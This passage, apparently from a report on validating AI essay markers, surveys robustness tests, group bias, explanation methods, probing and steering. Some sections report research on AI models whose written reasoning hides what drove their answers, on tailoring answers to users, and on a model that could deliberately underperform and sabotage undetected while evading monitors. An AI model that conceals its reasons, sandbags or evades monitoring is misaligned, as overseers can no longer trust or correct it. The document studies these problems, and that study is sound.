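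*Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) reports detailed tests of this kind on a marker for a situational judgement test. Students read or watch a scene, such as two friends clashing over how to run a group project, and write a short answer about what they would do. The marker uses GPT-5-series models to identify relevant behaviour in the answer, and a regression (a fitted formula) turns those features into a score from 1 to 5. The test measures skills such as collaboration and critical thinking, so good spelling and elaborate sentences should not earn marks.

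They selected 545 answers from 318 students, covering all 30 questions and spread as evenly as possible over the range of scores. They then altered each answer and scored it again. The last column of the table gives the change in score in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary between answers.

| Change | Average score | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | – |
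| Whole answer pasted in twice | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Added sentence naming the skill under test | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| Added summary of the scene | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Added stock sentence promising a respectful approach | 3.28 | 0.16 |
| Random errors in 30% of characters | 2.98 | −0.11 |
| Random errors in 40% of characters | 2.24 | −0.70 |
| Simpler words and sentences (reading grade 3.2) | 2.89 | −0.19 |
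| Harder words and sentences (reading grade 13.2) | 3.22 | 0.10 |
| Answer moved to another question on the same skill | 2.38 | −0.62 |
| Answer moved to a question on a different skill | 1.69 | −1.33 |

Adding a summary of the scene made answers 77% longer but did not change the average score, while pasting an answer in twice lowered it. Walsh and Ivan contrast this with an earlier study of a different type of neural marker, in which duplication raised scores by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 1 to 6. Spelling errors had little effect until more than 30% of characters were wrong, a level at which a person can barely read the text. That result is right for a test of collaboration, but would be grounds for rejecting the marker in an English writing exam.

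The stock sentence raised scores slightly, and a candidate can memorise it. Answers to the wrong question lost many marks, but even when the question concerned a different skill, only 35% of them received the minimum score of 1. Walsh and Ivan therefore see value in a separate check that flags unusual answers. They did not shuffle the text within answers, so their results do not show whether this marker lowers the score when sentences are in the wrong order.

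Both researchers work for Acuity Insights, the company that administers the test. They examined one marker for one assessment, which the company intends mainly for low-stakes feedback. The marker combines a language model with a separate formula, so the results may not apply to a model that gives the score directly. The average can also stay at 3.1 while some answers gain half a point and others lose half a point. A provider that uses the marker to decide who passes would need to know how many answers crossed the pass mark.

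An edit meant to preserve an answer's meaning can change it. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), replacing words with synonyms harmed a marker's reliability more than adding typing errors or extra words did. But the researchers examined two correct answers that the marker rejected after this change, and noted that a substitution can alter the meaning or break the grammar. The marker may have been right to reject such an answer. Someone therefore has to read a sample of the altered texts before treating a changed score as a fault in the marker.

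### Differences between traits and between groups

An average over all marks can hide a model's consistent errors on one part of the rubric. Kucia and colleagues looked for these errors by subtracting the human mark from the model's mark on each essay and averaging the differences. A negative average means the model marks more harshly than the humans did. One of their collections, ELLIPSE, contains 6,482 essays by English learners, each with a separate mark from 1 to 5 for six traits.

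With the shorter prompt, Llama 3.1 70B's marks were on average 0.12 points below the human markers' for cohesion, 1.04 points below for grammar and 1.05 points below for conventions, such as punctuation. The human markers may have made allowances for learners, but the prompt included no instruction to do so. In a different collection, the model's marks for content were 0.18 points above the human markers'.

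To find out how many human-marked essays an institution would need to detect such a difference, they started with a sample of five essays and added five at a time until a 95% confidence interval for the average difference no longer included zero. On ELLIPSE, at least nine in ten combinations of model, prompt and trait needed only five essays. Llama's overall mark for the American school essays was much closer to the human mark, so with the full rubric in the prompt, detecting its small bias took 515 essays in one part of the collection and 1,460 in the other. These figures are probably too low, because checking again after every five essays makes it more likely that the interval will exclude zero by chance.

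Kucia and colleagues recommend measuring the bias on a small set of essays and correcting for it. Adding a point to every grammar mark would fix the average but leave the essays in the same order. Llama's agreement with the human grammar marks was only 0.20, so harshness was probably not the whole problem. A single correction would also be unfair if the model were harsher on some candidates than on others.

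Checking for this means comparing groups of candidates, but simply comparing their average scores can mislead. In Gayed's collection, human markers had put 61% of essays by German speakers in the high band and 17% of those by Japanese speakers, so even a perfectly fair model would give the German speakers higher average scores. Gayed therefore compared essays that human markers had put in the same band.

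The model's overall rate of agreement with the human bands was 76.5% for German speakers and 79.1% for Japanese speakers, and at least 75% for each of the 11 first languages. The two groups differed much more within individual bands. Of the essays that people had rated high, the model also rated 85.6% high if the writer's first language was German, but only 51.6% if it was Japanese. In the middle band, agreement was higher for Japanese speakers (91.9%) than for German speakers (63.6%). The model was placing German speakers higher on the scale and Japanese speakers lower, so its errors fell in different bands and almost balanced out in the overall rates.

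The pattern extended beyond these two languages. In every band, essays by speakers of four European languages scored between 0.21 and 0.33 points higher than essays by speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. Among essays that people had put in the low band, the model placed 52% of the European group's in a higher band, compared with 34% of the East Asian group's.

Plasencia-Calaña (2025), in *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring*, describes several formal measures of fairness that can pick up such a gap. One of them, equal opportunity, requires that candidates who deserve a high score are equally likely to receive one whatever their group:

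$$\Pr(M = \text{high} \mid T = \text{high, group A}) = \Pr(M = \text{high} \mid T = \text{high, group B})$$

Here $T$ is the score a candidate deserves and $M$ is the score the model gives. Gayed's figures for the two sides are 0.856 for German speakers and 0.516 for Japanese speakers. A stricter measure, equalized odds, also requires that candidates who do not deserve a high score be equally likely to get one in both groups.

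The gap does not prove that the model is biased. Each band covers several scores, and German speakers in the high band may tend to be near its top and Japanese speakers near the bottom. The model's marks would then partly reflect real differences in quality. Or the model may be responding to sentence patterns and typical errors that the rubric does not count. Gayed could rule out uneven representation in the model's extra training as a cause. Korean and Spanish speakers had written nearly the same number of those 480 essays (56 and 52), yet the model placed Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it.

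The original human scores might help decide between the two remaining explanations, but the public collection contains only the bands. An exam provider checking its own scoring model would have the full scores. Its check would still treat the human marks as correct, so a model that had learned a bias from the human markers would pass. Matched pairs avoid this problem, but it is hard to change a writer's first language without changing the essay.

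### Searching for biases nobody has listed

All of these tests begin with a person who suspects something. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this step as well. They looked for attributes that change a model's decisions although the model does not mention them in its written reasoning. They use "bias" for any consistent effect of this kind, fair or unfair. For loan applications, the method works as follows:

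1. The software sorts the applications into ten groups of similar texts and picks three from each group. OpenAI's o3 model receives these 30 texts and proposes attributes that might influence a decision. It does not receive any of the decisions.
2. For each attribute, a language model writes instructions for adding it to an application and for removing it. GPT-4.1-mini uses them to create matched pairs, and GPT-5.2 rejects attributes whose pairs also differ in other ways. This check removed 42% of the candidates.
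3. The model under test decides the original applications and writes out its reasoning. If the reasoning cites an attribute as grounds for the decision in more than 30% of cases, the software drops that attribute.
4. The model decides both versions of each pair, starting with 20 applications from each group and doubling the number at each stage. The software applies McNemar's test with a Bonferroni correction, and sets an even stricter threshold in the early stages to allow for the repeated checks. It drops attributes that have almost no chance of reaching significance.
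5. At every stage, another language model reads the reasoning for the discordant pairs. The software drops an attribute if more than 30% of these responses cite it, and reports the ones that remain at the end.

They ran this search on seven models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3 (12B and 27B). They found 52 effects in three tasks, averaging 3.4 percentage points and ranging from 1.5 to 6.0. An effect of 3.4 points means the model accepted 3.4 more applications per hundred with one version than with the other.

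| Task | Inputs | Examples of effects, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 CVs, each with a job description | Claude Sonnet 4 favoured women by 5.1; QwQ-32B favoured Spanish speakers by 4.0 |
| Loans | 2,500 synthetic applications | Claude Sonnet 4 favoured ethnic minorities by 6.0; Gemma 3 27B favoured formal writing by 4.4 |
| University admission | 1,500 synthetic applications | QwQ-32B favoured women by 6.0; Gemma 3 12B disfavoured white-sounding names by 5.8 |

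All the gender effects favoured women, and all the effects of race or ethnicity favoured the group associated with a minority. Earlier researchers had found both kinds of effect by hand in the same hiring data. The preferences for Spanish, proficient English and formal writing were new findings.

In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4 assesses a loan application from a 55-year-old janitor with an income of $156,564. When the application describes him as Caucasian, the model rejects it, describing the income as implausible for a janitor and raising the possibility of fraud. When the application describes him as African American, the model approves it, describing the same income as strong. Neither response gives ethnicity as a reason. The responses in a single pair could differ by chance, since the researchers ran the models at a temperature of 0.7, but the 6-point gap comes from 1,490 pairs.

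For 17 of the 52 effects, the 95% confidence interval includes zero, although McNemar's test found them significant. This is probably because Arcuschin and colleagues calculated the intervals with a formula for two separate groups, which ignores the pairing. In the invented school example, an interval that uses the pairing runs from about 0.8 to 3.2 points, while a formula for separate groups gives roughly −2.4 to 6.4 if about half the candidates pass. The 17 effects may well be real, but their sizes are uncertain. Arcuschin and colleagues regard their effect sizes as lower bounds because the method is so cautious. But selecting only significant results tends to inflate estimates, since an effect is more likely to reach significance when chance has exaggerated it.

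They also tested the search on biases they had planted by instructing Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour certain attributes. The search found 34 of the 40 biases that the model was told to conceal, and correctly dropped all 40 that the model stated openly.

A finding of no effect is harder to interpret. With 1,600 pairs and a threshold of 0.1%, the test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 4.6 points and will often miss smaller ones. It cannot detect the effect of an attribute that o3 never proposed. It also drops attributes that a model mentions freely. Grok 4.1 Fast had no reported effects in university admissions, largely because it mentioned most demographic details in its reasoning, sometimes as an argument for admitting the applicant. An institution that wants to know whether race affects decisions at all would also have to examine the dropped attributes.

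All seven models date from 2025, and their successors may behave differently. Arcuschin and colleagues did not test essay marking, but they note that other measurements can replace the yes-or-no decision. An exam provider could measure the essay's score or whether it passes.

### How much a clean result can rule out

Suppose a provider tests 300 scripts, chosen at random from those it will have to mark, and finds no serious errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent tests would be

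$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

The provider therefore cannot rule out a serious error rate of about 1% with the usual 95% confidence. In an exam with 600,000 scripts, that would be 6,000 serious errors. As a rule of thumb, if $n$ tests find no serious errors, the true rate could still be up to $3/n$. Reducing the possible number of errors to 600 takes 3,000 tests without a serious error, and reducing it to 60 takes 30,000. Someone qualified also has to check each of those scripts, because an error can only be counted if a person can recognise it.

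The limit is much looser for small groups. If 2% of candidates speak Telugu at home, a random sample of 300 will include about six of them. Finding no errors in those six scripts is compatible with an error rate of up to 39% in that group. A provider concerned about a particular group has to sample it separately, as Gayed could with 1,100 essays for each language.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the real exam. A provider that tests three hundred edited copies of one essay learns mostly how the model scores that essay. Last year's scripts contain none of the tricks that candidates will try once they know a model is marking their work.

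## Explanations written by the model or fitted afterwards

Tests on hundreds of scripts show how a marker usually behaves, but a candidate who appeals wants to know about her own script. An exam provider that cannot study the model's internals can still offer her an explanation. It can delete parts of her essay, have the model score what remains, and fit a simple formula to the results. Or it can ask the model to explain its score in writing, which is much cheaper and gives her something she can read.

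### Scoring words by deleting them

LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods that work by deletion. They need only inputs and outputs, so a provider can use them through an API. LIME splits the essay into pieces, which may be words or sentences, makes many copies with random pieces missing, and has the model score every copy. It then fits a formula that predicts the score by adding up a value for each piece present:

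$$g(z) = w_0 + \sum_i w_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if the copy contains piece $i$ and 0 otherwise. The software chooses the values $w_i$ that minimize $\sum_z \pi(z)\,[f(z)-g(z)]^2$, where $f(z)$ is the model's score for a copy and $\pi(z)$ gives more weight to copies that keep more of the essay. A value of 0.4 for a sentence means copies with that sentence tend to score 0.4 higher than similar copies without it.

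SHAP builds on the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a joint payoff among the players of a game. The pieces of the essay are the players and the score is the payoff:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ pieces, $S$ is any selection that leaves out piece $i$, and $v(S)$ is the score of a text containing only the pieces in $S$. The formula gives the average rise in the score when piece $i$ is added, taken over every possible order of adding the pieces.

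Suppose a provider wants to divide the credit between two paragraphs of an essay, one giving evidence and one answering a counter-argument. The model's average scores are:

| Version of the essay | Average score |
|---|---|
| Neither paragraph | 2.1 |
| Evidence only | 2.7 |
| Counter-argument only | 2.5 |
| Both | 3.3 |

The evidence contributes 0.6 if it is added first and 0.8 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.7. The counter-argument contributes 0.4 or 0.6, so its value is 0.5. The two values sum to 1.2, the difference between 2.1 and 3.3. Deleting one paragraph at a time from the full essay would have given 0.8 and 0.6, which sum to 1.4, more than the two paragraphs contribute together.

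Two paragraphs require four versions of the essay, but 20 sentences require about a million and 300 words about $2 \times 10^{90}$. SHAP's general-purpose method therefore scores a sample of the possible versions and fits a formula like LIME's, with weights that make the values approximate Shapley values. The results can change with the sample. If the API returns only whole marks, most deletions don't change the mark, and some of the changes that do appear are random variation between runs.

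A larger sample does not solve the other problems. With half the words missing, the text the model scores is unlike any real script. Deleting a word also damages the grammar, so the score may fall because of the gap and not because the word was valuable. Deleting whole sentences does less damage, but an essay's organisation depends on more than any one sentence. The biggest problem for the appeal is that these methods divide credit among the things the candidate wrote, so they cannot show whether her essay missed a 4 because it lacked a counter-argument.

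According to Williamson, Lottridge and colleagues, who study automated scoring, judged in 2024 that saliency values could not yet satisfactorily explain marks from deep neural networks. Saliency values, which include LIME and SHAP, measure how much each part of an input matters. Deleting parts of a response may be more useful for broad questions about the marker. Ofqual requires marking to take account of all admissible evidence in a response, and Williamson points out that a black-box marker might ignore the second half of an essay without anyone knowing. A provider could test for this by removing the second half of several hundred good scripts and checking whether the marks fall.

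Gradient-based saliency avoids deleting anything. It measures how fast the score would change if the list of numbers representing a token changed slightly:

$$s_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i} \right\rVert$$

Here $e_i$ is the list of numbers for token $i$. Software computes these slopes for all tokens at once by working backwards through the layers, which requires the weights and activations. A standard API returns neither, so the method is available only if the provider runs the model itself or the model's host offers the calculation. A steep slope still may not predict the effect of a real edit, because a tiny change to a token's numbers does not turn it into another word.

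### Whether the stated reasons match the decision

A written rationale at least uses the language of the mark scheme. Whether it can have influenced the score depends partly on which the model writes first. A model writes one token at a time, so a rationale written after the score cannot have affected it. If the rationale comes first, it becomes part of the text from which the model computes the score and may affect the result, but so may anything else in the prompt.

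Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate, even if it does not list every internal computation. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought and found that 217 relied on the reasoning text as an account of how the model works. Of the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did so.

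Researchers usually measure faithfulness by changing one factor in the input, seeing whether the decision changes, and checking whether the rationale mentions that factor. Turpin and colleagues established this approach in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the correct answer always appeared in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote detailed justifications that never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks.

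*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) turned this kind of test into a general method that needs only API access. In its opening example, GPT-3.5 had to decide whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 runs. When the researchers swapped the genders and left everything else unchanged, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

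Their full method has a second model, GPT-4o, list the concepts in each question and write versions in which one concept is different or missing. The model under test answers each version 50 times. For each change, the method measures how far the distribution of answers moves:

$$D = \sum_y P'(y)\,\ln\frac{P'(y)}{P(y)}$$

$P(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to the original question and $P'(y)$ is its probability after the change. In the nursing example, the swap gives

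$$0.70\,\ln\frac{0.70}{0.26} + 0.30\,\ln\frac{0.30}{0.74} \approx 0.42$$

$D$ would be zero for a concept that makes no difference. A concept's causal effect is the average of $D$ over the changes to that concept. The method compares this effect with the share of explanations that give the concept as a reason, which is zero for gender. Faithfulness is the correlation between these two numbers across all the concepts in a question. It is near 1 if the explanations most often cite the concepts that matter most, and negative if they tend to cite the ones that matter least. Because 50 answers give noisy estimates, Matton and colleagues fitted one statistical model to all the questions, assuming that similar concepts have effects of similar size.

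The study tested three models on 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The ranges in brackets are 90% credible intervals.

| Model | Social-bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

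The intervals overlap too much to rank the models with any confidence, but the individual cases are more informative. One medical question concerned a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer, at 0.32, but none of its explanations mentioned it. All of them mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07. A doctor using the explanation to check the answer would have looked mainly at the wrong evidence.

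A model can also score high on faithfulness even when its explanations have serious omissions. GPT-3.5 scored highest on the social-bias questions, yet its explanations concealed social bias more often than GPT-4o's did. GPT-4o's explanations more often concealed the apparent effect of safety training. When asked whether a rich or a low-income volunteer was incompetent, GPT-4o declined to choose and said the question was ambiguous. Removing the information about wealth made the question no less ambiguous, but GPT-4o then frequently chose one of the men.

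### Reasoning models and planted hints

The models in *Walk the Talk?* are from 2024 or earlier. Reasoning models write much longer chains of thought, so they might omit less. Anthropic researchers tested this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

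Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, for example, and another claimed that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times. (Some of these switches may have been chance variation between runs.) Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint:

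$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{influenced answers that acknowledge the hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}}$$

The acknowledgement rate was 69.7% overall and ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not do consistently better. The rate also varied widely with the kind of hint. Models acknowledged a claim of unauthorised access to the answer key in 79.4% of cases, but the supposed earlier answer in only 35.5%.

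These percentages depend heavily on the test. A different classifier, which combined keyword rules with a panel of three other models, put the overall rate at 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, compared with 39% in Anthropic's study. Young's suggested reasons are more explicit hints, a looser standard for acknowledgement and possible updates to the hosted model. An institution should therefore be wary of a supplier that quotes a single faithfulness rate.

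Using a rough keyword search, Young also found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and zero. API customers whose provider withholds the reasoning could therefore miss most of these acknowledgements.

Hints in a question are an artificial case. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to how an institution might use a model that fetches its own documents. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on matters such as refugee resettlement, along with evidence of the user's views. The evidence was either in the user's message or in the result of a document search, and it was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the views.

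Gema and colleagues then counted how often, when an answer agreed with the user, the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor it. All 15 models recorded this less often when the evidence of the user's views came from a search than when it came from the user's message, and less often when they had to infer those views. The gap between message and search ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. An answer can agree with the user without being tailored, but the researchers reduced this problem by excluding cases where the model already took a firm position without the evidence. For a lender whose model retrieves an applicant's file, the result suggests that the reasoning text may be least informative about material in the file.

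Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that such tests confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one, because any short text leaves out some of what a model computes. They took chains of thought that had failed a hint test and replaced each with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, so the text had contributed to the answer even though it did not mention the hint. When they sampled 16 responses to questions with a professor's hint, Gemma 3 4B mentioned the hint at least once in nearly 90% of cases, while two small Llama models did so in less than 50%. Repeated sampling made little difference when the hint was in metadata or marked with black squares.

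This is a good reason not to assume that a chain of thought plays no part in the decision, but it does not help the candidate much. If the missing factor decided her mark, the rationale does not answer her question, even if every sentence in it played some part. Sixteen rationales would not help either unless the provider knew which one to believe.

The sentences of reasoning may also affect the answer less than they appear to. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tests this by removing one sentence at a time and checking whether the answer changes. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the steps changed the answer when removed. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 depended more on their steps. The tasks were classifying sentiment and solving school mathematics problems. Removing a sentence can also leave the answer unchanged because another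 sentence repeats it.

Newer models will not necessarily have more informative reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better able to control what appears in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from such adversarial tests, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. The tests measure whether a monitor can catch misbehaviour, not how well Astra would explain an essay score.

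Some of the concern is about Astra's design. It uses looped transformers, which pass the activations through the same layers several times, so the model can do more of its computation between one written word and the next. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody could read a model's reasoning steps.

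### Rationales for marks

None of these experiments involved marking essays, but researchers had already raised the problem there. In *Automated evaluation of written discourse coherence using GPT-4*, Naismith, Mulcaire and Burstein (2023) had the model rate the coherence of pieces of writing and found strong potential for ratings comparable to human ones, accompanied by clear rationales. However, in a passage that Williamson quotes, they warn that the rationales "may present rationalizations for decisions actually grounded in biasing features". A rubric in the prompt gives the model all the vocabulary it needs to write a plausible justification, regardless of what actually determined the score.

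This could happen with the penalty for informal language that Jadhav and colleagues found. They had told the models to ignore style, so a rationale that followed the instructions would not have mentioned informal language. A provider could extend their test to the rationales. Suppose it rewrites the slang in 1,000 essays and 120 marks rise. If the original rationales mention the informal language in 15 of those 120 cases, the disclosure rate is 12.5%. The provider would also have to mark the unaltered essays twice to see how many marks rise anyway.

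Research on marking has tended to judge rationales by other standards. *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* (2025) had GPT-4o compare 1,000 pairs of rationales, one from a large model and one from a smaller model trained for essay scoring. GPT-4o judged the smaller model's rationale at least as accurate in 66.7% of cases. Hua, Jiao and Song (2025), in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, measured how closely models' rationales resembled those of human markers. A rationale could be judged accurate and resemble a human marker's but still omit the reason for the mark. The same problem affects a recommendation, reported by Williamson, that experts evaluate a model's chain of thought as validity evidence. Experts can confirm that the text fits the construct, but not that the score came from that reasoning.

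A rationale can be useful without being faithful. Advice to add a counter-argument is good feedback if the essay lacks one, whether or not the omission lowered the candidate's mark. Naismith and colleagues likewise suggest on their conference poster that rationales could support revision and draw human graders' attention to useful information.

Rationales can also expose mistakes. If the comment accompanying the mark of 3 is that the essay has no counter-argument, but there is one in the fourth paragraph, the candidate has a specific error to contest. A Shapley value of 0.5 would not give her that. An examiner can check the comment by reading the script, without knowing what the model computed. The error would justify reviewing the mark but would not prove it wrong, because models sometimes reach correct answers despite errors in their written steps. Barez and colleagues describe a chain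 of thought that gives the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 without noting the change.

The examiner should probably mark the essay before reading the model's comment. Williamson cites evidence that people can be worse at checking work than at doing it themselves, particularly when most of what they check is correct. A fluent and mostly accurate comment could lead the examiner to give the same 3. The provider could then tell the candidate what the examiner found in her script and include the model's comment, but it should not present that comment as the reason she got a 3.

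## Examining the inside of an open-weight scorer

A model's written rationale for a mark may omit whatever produced the mark. An exam provider that has the model's weights can record the activations while the model marks an essay, change some of them partway through, and measure the effect on the score. A mechanistic explanation, which is an account of the internal computations behind an output, has to pass tests of this kind.

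Two studies apply such methods to essay marking. Huang and colleagues examined 25 models as they marked answers from BESTEP, an English test for college students in Taiwan. *Activations as Features* (Chi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used essays from a public marking competition to test whether the same methods work on held-out essay questions. Other researchers have studied the internal workings of models in more detail, but only in models that judge summaries or short sentences.

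### Predicting marks from activations

A probe is a simple formula that predicts something about a text from the activations, in this case those at the last position of the prompt. If $h$ is the list of activations there at one layer (4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B), a linear probe multiplies each entry by a weight of its own and adds up the results:

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$$

The researcher takes essays that people have already marked and chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise

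$$\sum_i (y_i - w \cdot h_i - b)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

Here $y_i$ is the human mark for essay $i$, and the second term keeps the weights small. Without precautions the result would be worthless, because a formula with 4,096 adjustable weights can reproduce 30 marks exactly even if the marks are random. Huang and colleagues therefore left out one essay, fitted the probe to the rest, predicted the missing mark, and repeated this for every essay. They then calculated

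$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the average human mark. $R^2$ is 1 if every prediction is right, zero if the probe does no better than giving everyone the average, and negative if it does worse.

The models studied came from 14 families, including Llama, Gemma and Mistral, and had between 0.13 and 10.31 billion parameters. All were base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The models that institutions rent are usually much larger and have had instruction training, so these results may not apply to them.

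| | Short answers | Opinion emails | Full essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 21 | 24 | 30 |
| Average length in words | 47 | 117 | 214 |
| Average $R^2$ at each model's best layer | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Models that beat chance | 9 of 25 | 22 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Huang and colleagues estimated what chance alone could produce by shuffling the human marks among the responses 1,000 times and fitting new probes each time. They also corrected for picking the best of 16 to 42 layers. The short-answer task had the least text, the fewest responses and a coarser scale, and any of these might explain its weak result.

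$R^2$ usually peaked before the final layer. By the final layer it had typically fallen by about a third, and in 14 of the 75 combinations of model and task it was below zero. A linear probe can therefore recover much more information about an essay's quality partway through the model's calculation than just before the model writes the score.

Chi and colleagues used a harder test, fitting each probe on essays from seven questions and testing it on essays from an eighth. They also took activations from individual attention heads instead of whole layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current position, followed by a block called an MLP, which processes each position separately. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so they fitted 1,024 probes for each trait and held-out question.

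The average quadratic weighted kappa with the best head was 0.654 for Qwen3-8B and 0.652 for Llama 2 7B. The best earlier system designed for unfamiliar questions had reached 0.597. But Chi and colleagues picked the best head by looking at the test essays, and the best of 1,024 results will partly reflect luck. They acknowledge that the comparison therefore does not show that their method is better. A provider marking a new question would have to choose a head before it had any marked answers.

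Their experiments with the prompt are easier to interpret. When they removed both the essay question and the instruction to assess a particular trait, Llama 2's figure fell from 0.652 to 0.527. Removing only the instruction lowered the figure more than removing only the question. The activations therefore reflect both the essay and what the model has been asked to assess, though they still contain a fair amount of the information when the model receives only the essay.

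### Decodable information and used information

A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Human markers tend to give longer essays higher marks, so if the activations record length, a probe could predict those marks quite well from length alone, even if length had no effect on the model's own score.

Huang and colleagues take two rules from earlier research. Hewitt and Liang argued in 2019 that a probe's accuracy means little without a control task, in which the probe is trained on arbitrary labels. If it learns those equally well, its accuracy reflects its capacity to memorise. *Inside the Scorer* shuffles the marks for a similar purpose. This control can show that the activations contain information about the marks. But Elazar and colleagues showed in 2021 that a model need not use a property just because a probe can decode it, so the only way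 to find out whether the model uses that information is to change the activations and see whether the score changes.

Across all 75 responses, the models' own scores had a median correlation of 0.41 with the human marks, which corresponds to an $R^2$ of at most 0.17. The probes did far better on each task, although they had the advantage of learning from human marks. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) calls this kind of difference the "internal–output gap" and reports that it can be large in models that compare or rate other models' answers.

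If an exam provider reported the probe's prediction as the mark, the probe would become a new marker, fitted to a few dozen or a few thousand human marks, and the provider would still have to explain to the candidate how it had reached her score. A more modest use is to choose which scripts a person should check. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) used activations associated with known scoring biases to predict when a model's judgement would fail. On three unfamiliar test sets the AUC was 0.82, meaning that a randomly chosen failure received a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success 82% of the time.

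### Steering the score

Steering is a causal test. The researcher finds a direction in the activations that corresponds to a feature such as better grammar, adds it while the model computes the score, and checks whether the score changes.

Huang and colleagues built these directions from 26 good responses. Llama 3.3 70B rewrote each response to make it worse on one criterion and, as far as possible, no other. To worsen the grammar, for example, it changed "Three tours will be given" to "Three tour will be give". The criteria were grammar, vocabulary, cohesion, spelling and punctuation, relevance to the task, and relevance of the argument, though no task used all six. Two trained BESTEP markers checked all 104 damaged versions separately and identified the intended criterion every time.

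The direction for a criterion is the average difference between the activations for the good and damaged versions, scaled to length one:

$$v = \frac{\bar{h}_{\text{good}} - \bar{h}_{\text{damaged}}}{\lVert \bar{h}_{\text{good}} - \bar{h}_{\text{damaged}} \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two such directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. After a correction for noise, the similarity was 0.49 between grammar and vocabulary and −0.10 between grammar and relevance of the argument. In the emails and full essays, a criterion's direction was usually closer to the same criterion's direction in another task than to the other criteria's directions in its own task, but in the short answers it usually wasn't. Grammar and spelling had a similarity of 1.00 in the short answers. This may be partly because one damaged version of the texts, meant to contain only spelling and punctuation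 errors, had also lost capital letters at the start of sentences.

Chi and colleagues used a related method and found less separation between trait directions. For five of their eight questions, the average similarity between directions was above 0.8 in all three models they compared. They did not steer the models with these directions, so they could not tell whether any direction affected a score.

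To steer, Huang and colleagues replaced the activations $h$ at one layer, for every token in the prompt, with

$$h' = h + \alpha\, m\, v$$

where $m$ is the typical length of the activation lists at that layer and $\alpha$ ranged from 0.05 to 0.5. They read off the expected score before and after. On a response with damaged grammar they tried the grammar direction and then directions for other criteria, and they repeated this for every kind of damage.

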